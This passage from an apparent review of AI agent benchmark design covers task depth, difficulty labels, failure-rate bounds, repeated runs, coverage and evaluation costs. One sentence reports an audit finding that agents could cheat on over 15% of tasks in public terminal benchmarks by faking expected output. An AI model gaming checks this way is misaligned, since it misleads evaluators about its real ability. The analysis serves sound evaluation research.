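A benchmark of single repairs would give the agent a score of 80%, however many repairs it included, and its users could easily miss that the agent completes jobs needing several repairs less often. An evaluator could estimate the success rate on a whole job by multiplying the success rates of its repairs, but would need to know how many repairs the job requires, whether a failed repair blocks the next one, and whether the agent can recover. Running some whole jobs is the most direct way to measure that rate.

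The cause matters more to a developer. If errors only compound, raising the success rate on each repair from 80% to 90% would lift the rate for all four from 41% to 66%. If the agent completes all four only a quarter as often as compounding predicts, and that ratio stays the same, the improvement would lift the rate only from 10% to 16%. In that case, the developer might gain more by having the agent check its earlier work or by giving it a clean copy of the code.

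In ChainSWE, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when working from corrected code, but completed only 17.0% of chains when working from their own code. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 90% of that drop appeared even when every bug in the chain started from corrected code. A benchmark that tested only single bugs would have hidden almost all of the drop from users.

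## How can we tell whether a task labelled harder really is harder?

Every comparison between simple and complex tasks assumes that the benchmark's designers sorted the tasks correctly. Suppose an agent passes 80% of the truly easy tasks and 40% of the truly hard ones, but a third of the labels in each group are wrong. It will score 67% on the tasks labelled easy and 53% on those labelled hard. The 40-point gap shrinks to 13, and an evaluator could conclude that the agent copes well with complexity. If the labels are no better than chance, the gap disappears, and adding difficulty levels reveals no more than adding tasks of the same difficulty.

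Bad labels can also make agents appear to have a weakness they don't have. If agents fail the tasks labelled hardest more often because the checks on those tasks are faulty, the lower score looks like a problem with the agents.

### Labels from the generator

When a language model generates tasks, it often labels their difficulty too. These labels record the kind of task the designers requested, which may differ from what the model produced. Huang and colleagues compared labels with published pass rates, using a rank correlation that would be −1 if pass rates always fell as the labels rose and 0 if the two were unrelated. The correlation was only −0.07 to −0.11 for three sets of generated terminal tasks, compared with −0.46 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the people who write the tasks also rate them. No correlation could be calculated for a fourth set because all its tasks are labelled "medium".

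The comparison somewhat favours the human authors. Their ratings were checked against pass rates averaged over 15 leaderboard submissions, while the labels on the generated tasks were checked against pass rates from only one or two models per set. Pass rates from so few models are noisier, which pulls any correlation towards zero. But noise is probably not the whole explanation, because the labels in the task files of another collection, TerminalWorld-Verified, had no correlation with the results of eight models. The human ratings are also far from perfect, since their correlation of −0.46 with pass rates accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the tasks' ranks.

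### Counting the turns agents take

Another common method is to run agents and count their turns. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 108 office and technical tasks, such as collecting homework from an inbox, running each student's program and entering the grades. They averaged each task's turns across all models, then used those averages to divide the tasks into three equal groups called Easy, Medium and Hard.

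Success was generally lower in groups with more turns, but Medium and Hard did not differ significantly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. Each group has only 36 tasks, and each model attempted each task three times. For an agent that passes about 40%, the difference between two groups has a standard error of roughly 7 to 12 points, so the better results on Hard could be due to chance.

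A bigger problem is that the number of turns depends on the agent as well as the task. On the same 108 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8 turns and Qwen3 Coder averaged 28. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed only 3.7% of its attempts, so greater skill doesn't explain its shorter runs. A task can look easy because an agent gave up early, or hard because the agent kept repeating a failed command. Li and colleagues suspect that models often stop before they have explored enough. If so, the Easy group may include some tasks that agents failed quickly.

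Counting only successful runs would solve the problem of early quitting, but agents would still differ in how much they do per turn. One model might send ten commands together, while another might send them one at a time and read each result. Huang and colleagues looked at 170 terminal tasks that a model had passed in six to ten turns without pressure to finish quickly, and found that one turn was enough for 96 of them.

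### Work, depth and a turn limit

Huang and colleagues instead measure a terminal task's work and depth. Work is the fewest lines of commands that would complete the task if the agent already knew the machine's state, and depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence. Creating fifty user accounts from a list takes a lot of work but has a depth of one, because a single script can do it. Finding out why a server won't start may take only a few commands, but each one depends on the last error message.

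The formal definition of depth is

D* = min over strategies π of max over starting states e of n(π, e)

where n(π, e) is the number of turns that strategy π needs when the machine starts in state e. The starting states are all those that the agent cannot tell apart before it acts, for example because the instruction doesn't mention which version of a program the machine has. Taking the maximum means that a strategy cannot rely on a lucky guess about the machine. A dependency adds no turn if the agent can plan for it, because a script can check the version and choose between two commands. An unfamiliar error message does add a turn, because the agent has to read it before it can write a fix.

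Huang and colleagues estimate a task's depth by limiting the agent's turns. They tell the agent that it has at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, and the harness stops the run at the limit. The smallest limit under which the agent passes is the task's estimated depth. They estimate work from the number of lines in the reference solution. Each task has only one starting state in these runs, so a lucky guess can make the task look shallower than it is.

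The estimate also depends on how well the model can combine commands once it knows the turn limit. In a calibration test, every task had ten simple steps that a script could finish in two or three turns. With a limit of three turns, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash passed all 12 runs. The older DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed none, because it kept working through the steps one or two turns at a time. Huang and colleagues therefore measured depth with the first two models and took the lower estimate.

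Huang and colleagues sampled 734 tasks from six existing datasets. Language models generated four of the datasets, and people wrote or reviewed the other two. The last row of the table shows new tasks that Huang and colleagues built themselves. All columns after the first count only solved tasks, meaning those that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed at least once without a limit.

| Dataset | Solved / sampled | Depth of 3 or less (%) | Median turns without a limit | Median depth | Median work (lines) |
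|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax (generated) | 94 / 100 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 58 |
| FACET (generated) | 53 / 210 | 92 | 7 | 2 | 204 |
| SETA (generated) | 91 / 100 | 98 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| RST (generated) | 58 / 200 | 79 | 7 | 2 | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (human) | 37 / 39 | 89 | 8 | 1 | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified (human) | 68 / 85 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| New tasks | 54 / 105 | 0 | 45 | 40 | 315 |

Of the 296 solved tasks in the generated datasets, 278 (94%) passed within three turns. In TMax and SETA, a model could pass nearly nine in ten by sending every command at once, without reading any output. The generated tasks differed from human ones mostly in requiring more work, with a median of 68 lines compared with 17, and were only slightly shallower.

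The 94% applies only to tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a fairly cheap model, could solve. Nearly half of the 734 tasks have no estimate because it failed them. Most of these come from FACET and RST, and some may be much deeper than the ones it solved. Where results were available, Huang and colleagues also sampled only tasks, or groups of related tasks, that some model had already passed. This left out many of the hardest tasks in TMax.

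### Are deeper tasks harder?

A shallow task could still be difficult if the one script it needs is hard to write. Huang and colleagues therefore compared depth with other models' published pass rates on the two human datasets. Among tasks requiring similar amounts of work, deeper ones tended to have lower pass rates (rank correlation −0.31). Once they accounted for depth, the number of turns a model took when it had no turn limit had no clear relationship with the pass rate (+0.06).

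Part of the correlation with depth could come from the method. If a model rarely passes a task, it may by bad luck fail both runs at a limit that was sufficient, and the task will look deeper than it is. Hard tasks would then seem deep even if depth had nothing to do with their difficulty. But when Huang and colleagues kept only the tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed in both unlimited runs, the correlation became stronger (−0.43).

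Depth and amount of work seem to make a task harder only in combination. Huang and colleagues split the human-curated tasks into four groups, at a depth of two and at the median amount of work, then ranked each task's pass rate within its dataset from 0 (hardest) to 1 (easiest). Tasks that were deep and also required a lot of work averaged 0.29. The other three groups averaged between 0.53 and 0.59, so tasks with only one of these properties were no harder than tasks with neither.

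This seems to conflict with the document test by Willette and colleagues, in which accuracy fell as models had more records to process. The results probably differ because those models had to write out every record themselves, whereas an agent with a terminal can write one loop that handles ten records or ten thousand. Adding operations is therefore a poor way to make a task harder if the agent can automate them.

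### Tasks built to be deep

Huang and colleagues built the 105 new tasks by having an agent work in real software and write each task in segments, usually six. The agent carried out each segment before describing it, and looked for at least one step where the usual approach went wrong. The next segment had to use the result of that step. In one task, the tested agent packages a networking plugin to run on another machine. An ordinary archive unpacks without an error, but the plugin doesn't work in its new location because its files still point to the old one.

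Forty-four of the 54 solved tasks had a depth of 40 or more. For 35 of the new tasks, an older task existed in the same environment, and the new one was deeper every time, so the complexity of the software alone does not explain the depth. In 26 of those pairs, the older task had a depth of one.

On the new tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol 44%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 40%, MiMo-V2.6-Flash 30%, GPT-6 Luna 20% and GLM-5.3-Flash 17%. The score for Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaves out 15 tasks on which it gave no valid answer, mostly because a safety filter refused them. The new tasks separate some models far better than older ones do. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads GLM-5.3-Flash by 23 points on the new tasks but by only 6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where their developers report scores of 90.6% and 84.3%.

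Huang and colleagues also calculated each model's average success rate per segment, counting only runs that had reached that segment. The average was 88% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 74% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Over six segments, these rates compound to 47% and 16%. These figures match the observed rates by definition, because the average is a geometric mean, so the match is not evidence that compounding explains the results.

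GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash submitted unchecked work within three turns in 18% and 20% of all their runs, respectively. In one segment of a failed run, GPT-6 Luna had to run five operations in a fixed order and sent all five commands together. The first command stopped to wait for confirmation and read the commands after it as input, so the operations ran in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna then ended the segment without reading the output.

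On most of the older tasks, an agent can succeed by sending everything at once and not looking at the result. Adding a thousand more of these tasks would not show that the habit is dangerous, and might even give agents with the habit higher scores. This is good evidence that varying complexity reveals weaknesses that more tasks of the same difficulty would hide. However, the deep tasks are also larger and contain deliberate traps, so depth may not be the only reason the habit becomes harmful.

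### Difficulty written into the code

A designer who wants to grade tasks before running any agent needs features that predict failure. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (August 2026) looked for them in 45,769 software repairs from 1,553 code repositories. One agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands harness, attempted each repair about five times on average. It passed half of the tasks on every attempt, failed a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

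The study measured 54 features of the reference solution, the repository and the wording of the request, then trained a statistical model on them to predict whether at least one attempt at a task would succeed. On tasks not used in training, the model reached an AUC of 0.863, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.846 with solution features alone, 0.839 with repository features alone and 0.599 with wording features alone. The strongest predictors of failure were how many lines the solution deletes, how many separate places it edits, and how far apart those places are.

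The repository result may be inflated. The study split tasks at random, with about 29 tasks per repository, so most test tasks came from a repository that also appeared in training. A flexible model could identify a repository from its number of files and folders, then predict that repository's usual pass rate. Testing on repositories kept entirely out of training would show how well the features work on unfamiliar code.

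Wording affected the predictions more for tasks of middling difficulty than for the hardest tasks. A feature of the wording was one of the five largest influences on the prediction for 70.3% of tasks with a predicted success rate near the average of 68.5%, compared with 6.8% of the hardest tasks. These features count things like pronouns and chains of conjunctions and cannot detect a missing detail, so the weak overall effect of wording doesn't contradict Pu and colleagues' finding that leaving out information makes agents fail.

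The study proposes that evaluators report success separately for each quarter of the tasks, from easiest to hardest. Suppose two updates each raise an agent's overall success rate from 50% to 55%. One might add 20 points in the easiest quarter and the other 20 points in the hardest. Reporting scores by quarter reveals this difference, which the overall score hides, without anyone having to write a new task.

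Each quartile has only a quarter of the tasks, however, so its standard error is about twice that of the full benchmark. With 500 tasks and a success rate near 50%, it would be about 4.5 points instead of 2.2. The quartile boundaries also depend on the reference agent, and an agent that searches folders differently might have less trouble with large repositories. The study is also limited almost entirely to repositories written in Python.

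A similar search among METR's tasks found very little. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment and graded the task on about 25 features, such as whether the agent could easily check its score, whether the task resembled common training tasks, and whether it consisted of much shorter subtasks. The analysis then tested how well a set of these features predicted whether four strong models did better or worse than METR's curve would suggest from how long the task takes humans.

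Only one feature, whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, had a significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures. The three features that had seemed most promising beforehand all had small effects, one of them opposite to the expected direction.

The two results are compatible. The software study predicted success, while the METR analysis tried to predict what remained after accounting for human time, which already carries much of the information about difficulty. The METR analysis also had far fewer tasks, and errors in the human times add noise to that remainder. The confidence intervals are wide, so real effects are still possible. Still, designers should be wary of assuming that a plausible feature, such as a lack of quick feedback, will make a level harder.

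### Bigger is not the same as harder

Some professional task writers reject size as a measure of difficulty. Bercovich (2026), who has written and reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench, argues in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that asking an agent to extract more images, or to do more of the same for longer, does not improve a task. He writes that "real difficulty is conceptual" and lies in finding an approach and working out what to do when it fails.

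One of his own tasks shows why running time is a poor measure of difficulty. The agent must install Windows XP in a virtual machine within two hours. The installation alone takes 30 to 60 minutes, during which the agent mostly waits. The hard part is preparing a disc with every setting the installer might need, because a single missing setting opens a window that stops the installation.

Bercovich also warns about clerical difficulty, where an agent may solve the problem and still fail because it wrote a dollar sign in a field where the check expected a plain number. Such mistakes matter in real work, but a benchmark full of tasks that invite them measures attention to formatting. If the top level of a benchmark has longer and stricter output requirements, success rates will fall there even if the problems themselves are no harder.

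In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) turned a similar view into a rule. They built computer tasks for 200 applications, including 200 very long tasks that often take more than 200 steps. Every long task had to be harder and longer than the existing ones for its application, but not "artificially hard". The rule forbids chaining together a hundred simple subtasks, even though most agents would probably fail such a task. As a rough test, a task that takes more than 250 words to describe probably contains too many simple subtasks.

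The word limit is easy to apply, but it lets through some padded tasks and rejects some good ones. METR's example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems can be stated in a short sentence, though the rule should exclude such chains. The deep tasks from Huang and colleagues have a median of about 1,400 words of instructions in total, so nearly all of them would exceed the limit as single tasks. A turn limit measures the intended property more directly, at least for terminal tasks, because an agent can often finish many independent subtasks in a few turns.

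Neither guideline comes with an experiment that compares padded tasks with conceptually hard ones. The best model passed 27.5% of the long tasks from Aggarwal and colleagues, but this doesn't prove that the rule worked. They studied where agents had failed on earlier tasks and built new tasks around those failures, which would lower success whether or not the new tasks were padded.

Padded tasks can still measure how reliably an agent finishes long routine jobs. The guidelines make more sense as advice about diagnosis. A designer who wants to find out whether an agent can solve a harder problem shouldn't just give it more chances to make mistakes.

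### Checking the grades against results

Bercovich thinks running models is the best way to find out how hard a task is, because human intuition is unreliable. A model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but may get stuck in an interactive program that people find simple. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports the same mismatch for desktop work, where 76.3% of tasks estimated to take a person more than two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those estimated to take under 30 minutes.

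A high failure rate alone doesn't make a task a good example of a hard problem, because a task that no correct solution can pass would have the highest failure rate. Bercovich suggests running a strong agent about five times and reading the failures to see what they have in common. In one failed task, GPT-5 had opened the text editor nano and could not work out how to use it. That is a real weakness, but it would be misleading to count it as evidence that the underlying problem was hard.

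Tasks with high pass rates need checking too. An audit that Bercovich worked on found that agents could cheat on more than 15% of the tasks in five public terminal benchmarks, for example by faking the expected output. A hard task with such a loophole may have a high pass rate and be ranked among the easiest.

Huang and colleagues tested whether supposedly hard steps matter by removing the key step from each segment's reference solution and running the rest. The shortened solution failed the checks in 598 of 604 segments, so an agent could rarely pass by skipping the hard step. The following segment also failed in 421 of 500 cases, which shows that most segments depended on the one before. Designers of other graded benchmarks could run the same test, since it needs only a reference solution, not an agent.

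Measured difficulty still depends on which agents attempt the tasks. *DARE* (2026), a method for predicting which software tasks agents will fail, found that tasks keep a broadly similar order of difficulty across different groups of agents, which suggests that a set of levels could be reused. But a task with a given failure rate can be relatively easy in one benchmark and relatively hard in another, so *DARE* ranks tasks within each benchmark and treats a level as specific to the agents tested on it.

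A difficulty ranking depends less on any one agent when it pools results from many. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) pools results from 497 combinations of model and harness and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. But its agents date from 2023 to 2026, so an average over all of them may be a poor guide to which tasks are hard for the newest. Bercovich says that many tasks he reviewed for Terminal-Bench 2.0 seemed reasonable then but would be too easy by April 2026.

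## When is it still worth adding tasks of the same difficulty?

Benchmark designers often drop tasks that agents nearly always pass, because those tasks no longer help rank agents. But a company that wants an agent to handle refunds unsupervised needs to know how often the agent will get a routine refund wrong, and measuring that takes many routine tasks, even if they are easy.

### Showing that failures are rare

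Suppose an agent passes n independent tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate were q, the chance of such a record would be (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the q that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

because ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show a failure rate below 1%, an agent must pass 299 tasks in a row. If it fails once, the evaluator needs about 473 tasks to establish the same bound. Good agents can easily miss the target too. One that fails only 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of passing all 299.

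Many benchmarks have too few tasks to rule out a low failure rate. The ten that Asgari and colleagues studied have between 45 and 607 tasks. A perfect score would still be compatible with a failure rate of 6.4% on the smallest and 0.5% on the largest.

Faulty tasks matter more at this level of reliability. If 1% of tasks have checks that reject every correct solution, even a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of passing all 299 tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, partly because it would be sensitive to broken tasks. Measuring one would also take many more tasks, all very short, and METR says that such tasks are harder to design and that it is harder to measure reliably how long people take on them.

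A 99% figure would also be unstable. METR's fitted curve puts the horizon at success rate p at

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β the slope. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, the 99% horizon comes to roughly 20 seconds. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass, the implied 99% horizon rose more than tenfold, to about four minutes. A few careless mistakes on short tasks account for the whole difference.

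Results on harder tasks can't replace results on short ones, because agents occasionally fail even trivial tasks. One of METR's alternative curves therefore caps success at 99.5%, a figure inspired by research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. An agent would have to pass about 600 trivial tasks in a row to rule out a 0.5% failure rate with 95% confidence.

The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the suite's 82 tasks of up to four minutes add almost no information about Claude Opus 4.6, which passes 98% of them. That is correct for the 50% horizon. For a 99% horizon, these tasks would be the most important evidence, and there are too few of them. Even if the model passed all 82, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be 3.6%.

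Many short tests can also help show that an agent is unlikely to complete a long, dangerous task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones, where the evaluator starts the agent just before each milestone ten times and the agent fails every time. If the agent passed each milestone 8.8% of the time, there would be only a 2.5% chance of forty failures in a row, and its chance of passing all four milestones in a row would be about 0.006%. Forty failed runs of the whole task would only support an upper limit of 8.8% on its success rate per run.

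How much this proves depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, the record limits its chance of finishing to at most 1% over as many as 169 attempts at single milestones. If it keeps its progress, that limit holds for only 10 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the agent never does better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, an assumption the test does not check.

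A large set of equally difficult tasks is good for bounding how often an agent fails, but slow at finding the worst failures. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) argues for concentrating runs on scenarios where failure seems likely and would do the most damage. This will find more serious failures with the same budget, but the raw failure rate will overstate how often the agent fails, because the sample over-represents risky cases.

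### Why repeated runs do not replace new tasks

Running one task 300 times is cheaper than writing 300 tasks, but it answers a narrower question, since retries reduce only one of the two parts of the variance that Miller separated. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of the average success rate over M tasks, each run N times, as

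(τ² + w/N) / M

where τ² is the variance in the agent's true success rate from task to task, and w is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms.

Near GPT-5's horizon, one run on each of 100 tasks gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, again assuming that GPT-5 passes the mixed third of tasks half the time. Unlimited runs on the same 100 tasks would reduce the error only to 4.1, while one run on each of 200 tasks would reduce it to 3.5.

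The difference is larger for rare failures. Suppose an agent passes 30 tasks ten times each. If failures occur at random in any run, 300 passes mean the failure rate is at most about 1%. If the agent fails certain tasks every time and never fails the others, there are only 30 independent results, and the agent could still fail up to 9.5% of tasks every time. Repeated runs cannot reveal failures on tasks outside the benchmark. *FIRE* (2026), a study of ways to make agents more reliable, ran 300 attempts in its main experiment but bases its statistics on the 30 tasks, because attempts at the same task share a prompt, environment and check.

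Agents' failures can be very consistent. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions made another 664 attempts at those 83 tasks and succeeded ten times. The study does not attribute these successes to the modifications, because a few would be expected by luck.

Repeated runs are the right choice when the evaluator cares about a fixed list of jobs. A company whose agent produces the same 30 reports every month should test the agent on them many times. Milletarì and Kundu point out that enough runs can make the estimate for a fixed set as precise as anyone likes, but cannot correct for a set that doesn't represent the work.

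### Equally hard tasks can test different skills

New tasks of the same difficulty can also test skills that the old ones missed, though adding them is not uniform expansion in the strict sense.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how much the relative performance of models varies between tasks and between benchmarks. On the scale of its statistical model, the standard deviation is 0.88 between tasks in the same benchmark and 0.52 between benchmarks, though the benchmark estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.80. Averaging over 100 tasks in one benchmark would reduce the task variation to about 0.09 but leave the benchmark variation at 0.52. An evaluator who wants a ranking that holds on other benchmarks will therefore usually gain more from adding a second benchmark than from adding another thousand tasks to the first.

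The same can be true within one benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) reran comparisons between agents on subsets of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repair tasks. With three quarters of the tasks, the share of comparisons without a clear winner fell below the study's 25% target when every code repository contributed at least one task, but stayed above it when repositories contributed in proportion to their size.

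*A Matter of TASTE* measures coverage by the order in which a correct solution calls its tools. It starts from τ²-Bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The 50 airline tasks require only 30 different sequences of tools. One measure of coverage is the average number of edits needed to turn one task's sequence into another's, where replacing a tool with a similar one counts as a smaller edit. Another is the share of runs of two to six tools that are distinct.

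Authors usually write a scenario first and then work out which tools it needs. TASTE reverses this order:

1. A simple statistical model learns which tools plausibly follow one another, using a language model's verdicts on thousands of sequences.
2. It generates 2,000 different sequences, groups similar ones, and takes a central sequence from each group.
3. A language model writes a customer request and database records to fit each sequence, and an agent with partial hints has to solve the task to show that it is possible.
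4. Another model makes the task harder, for example by making the customer vague or adding a fully booked flight on the right route.

All 50 new airline tasks have different sequences. The average number of edits needed to turn one sequence into another rose from 3.8 to 8.4, and the share of distinct short runs rose from 37% to 78%. Asking a language model for more variety worked less well. Of the 100 airline sequences GPT-6 Luna wrote, 56 were different, compared with 68 of 100 from TASTE's statistical model.

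Agents did much worse on the new tasks. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate fell from 82% to 56% on airline tasks, from 87% to 55% on retail tasks and from 94% to 61% on telecom tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each passed 72% of the old airline tasks, but Gemini passed 34% of the new ones and Claude passed 64%.

Better coverage may have little to do with these drops. The new airline tasks require an average of 11.4 tool calls instead of 2.8, and TASTE deliberately made them harder. A smaller test on AppWorld, where agents write programs that use everyday apps, better separates the effect of variety from that of difficulty. Four agents passed between 84% and 86% of tasks built from varied sequences before hardening, and between 50% and 60% after. Variety alone did not expose a weakness or distinguish the agents,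 although the unhardened tasks had unusually explicit instructions and each agent had only one run per task.

The simulated customer also affects the ranking. On the new airline tasks, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Flash by 15 points when Gemini played the customer and lost by 22 when GPT-5.2 played the customer. Adding tasks with the same simulated customer would make either result more precise but would not show that it depends on the customer.

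### Work that benchmarks leave out

A set of tasks can cover many tools without covering many jobs. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks with a US government database of occupations. They analysed a sample of about 10,000 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks.

The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields involve mostly digital work but appear rarely:

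| Field | Share of work that is digital (%) | Share of benchmark examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88 | 1.4 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71 | 0.7 |
| Legal | 70 | 0.3 |

Benchmarks also focus on finding information and working with computers, and have few tasks that involve dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers favour work with clear instructions and results that software can check.

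A benchmark's size is a poor guide to its coverage. WebShop has 12,251 shopping tasks and touches 8.7% of the work domains, while GDPval has 220 tasks and touches 47.8%. Adding twelve thousand more shopping tasks wouldn't widen WebShop's coverage, but adding a hundred legal tasks could reveal a weakness even if they were no harder than the shopping ones. However, a task that matches a field isn't necessarily realistic, and many benchmark tasks are simplified fragments of the job.

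Wang and colleagues also measure how complex a task an agent can handle alone. They use a language model to divide the record of an agent's run into a hierarchy of meaningful steps. For example, it might group many clicks into the step "edit layout and theme". A task's complexity is the number of steps at the finest level of this hierarchy. An agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, such as 80%.

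This measure ignores repeated clicks, but it is still based on agents' actions, so a roundabout solution may make a task look more complex. When another language model compared tasks from neighbouring levels, it rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had six steps or fewer, so benchmarks provide little evidence about agents' autonomy in other fields.

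Measuring autonomy this way requires many tasks of the same difficulty at each level of complexity. To show with 95% confidence that an agent passes more than 80% of tasks at one level, an evaluator needs at least 14 tasks, even if the agent passes them all. If the agent's true success rate is 90%, the evaluator needs roughly 80 tasks to have a good chance of showing that it exceeds 80%. A benchmark with ten levels and five tasks at each could not establish the agent's autonomy.

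### What long tasks cost

People's time is a major cost of long tasks. A METR researcher, writing personally in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), estimates that two human timings for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, or about $20,000 per task before design costs. TASTE's automatically generated tasks cost about $2.50 each, but nobody timed people on them.

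Time is an obstacle as well as money. Commenters familiar with METR's benchmark say, in replies to the blog post about it, that even the suite's incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years to collect. Long tasks can also become outdated before they are ready. METR and the research group Epoch AI built MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, and agents solved part of it during development.

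MirrorCode shows how to avoid some of the cost. Its designers can make a task longer by choosing a bigger program, and the original program provides the right answers. They did not pay people to complete the tasks, so the human completion times are guesses, as one designer says in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. Guessed times are a serious problem for measuring a time horizon but not for ranking agents.

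Running agents is usually cheaper than timing people. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or less than $2 per run. The average cost of evaluating one agent ranged from $13 on a set of scientific tasks to more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, a set of web tasks. They did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

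### Dividing one budget

An evaluator with $200,000 for human timings could buy 640 hours at the rate implied by the million-dollar estimate. With two timings per task, those hours would cover 640 half-hour tasks, ten 32-hour tasks, or a mix of 80 half-hour, 20 two-hour, ten eight-hour and five 32-hour tasks.

The two agents from the earlier example, one logit apart in ability, pass 95% and 98% of the half-hour tasks. If the difficulty of the 32-hour tasks is midway between their abilities, the agents pass 38% and 62% of those. If difficulty also rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, the weaker agent's true 50% horizon is about 18 hours. Each agent attempts each task once.

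| Tasks | Gap between the agents, in standard errors | Lowest failure rate that a clean record could establish | 95% interval for the weaker agent's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 half-hour tasks | 2.9 | 0.5% on half-hour tasks | none |
| 10 32-hour tasks | 1.1 | 26% on 32-hour tasks | none |
| 115 tasks of four lengths | 1.8 | 3.7% on half-hour tasks | 5 to 65 hours |

For a given budget, the half-hour tasks rank the two agents best, even though both agents pass nearly all of them. A 32-hour task provides about nine times as much information about which agent is better, but timing humans on it costs 64 times as much. The advantage of short tasks disappears if designing and checking a task takes about seven hours regardless of its length, and with more design time the long tasks are better. An evaluator who only wants a ranking could skip the human timings, which would make long tasks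 relatively cheaper.

The short tasks are clearly better for bounding a failure rate, if the evaluator cares about short tasks. Neither of these agents would pass all 640. If the stronger one failed 12, the evaluator could conclude that its failure rate on such tasks is below about 3%, but would not learn anything directly about its failure rate on longer tasks.

Only the mixed set can show the task length at which success falls, because each of the other two contains tasks of a single length. The estimate is still very imprecise. Its upper limit is 13 times its lower limit, which makes the interval about as wide as the one METR published for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the money goes on the long tasks, yet the set has only five of the longest.

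Ranking agents by short tasks also assumes that short and long tasks measure the same ability. If agents fail half-hour tasks mainly through carelessness, running 640 of them will show which agent is more careful, but that agent may not be the one that does better on a week of work. Similarly, in the office tasks of Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell far behind GPT-5.2 only when there was a lot to read.
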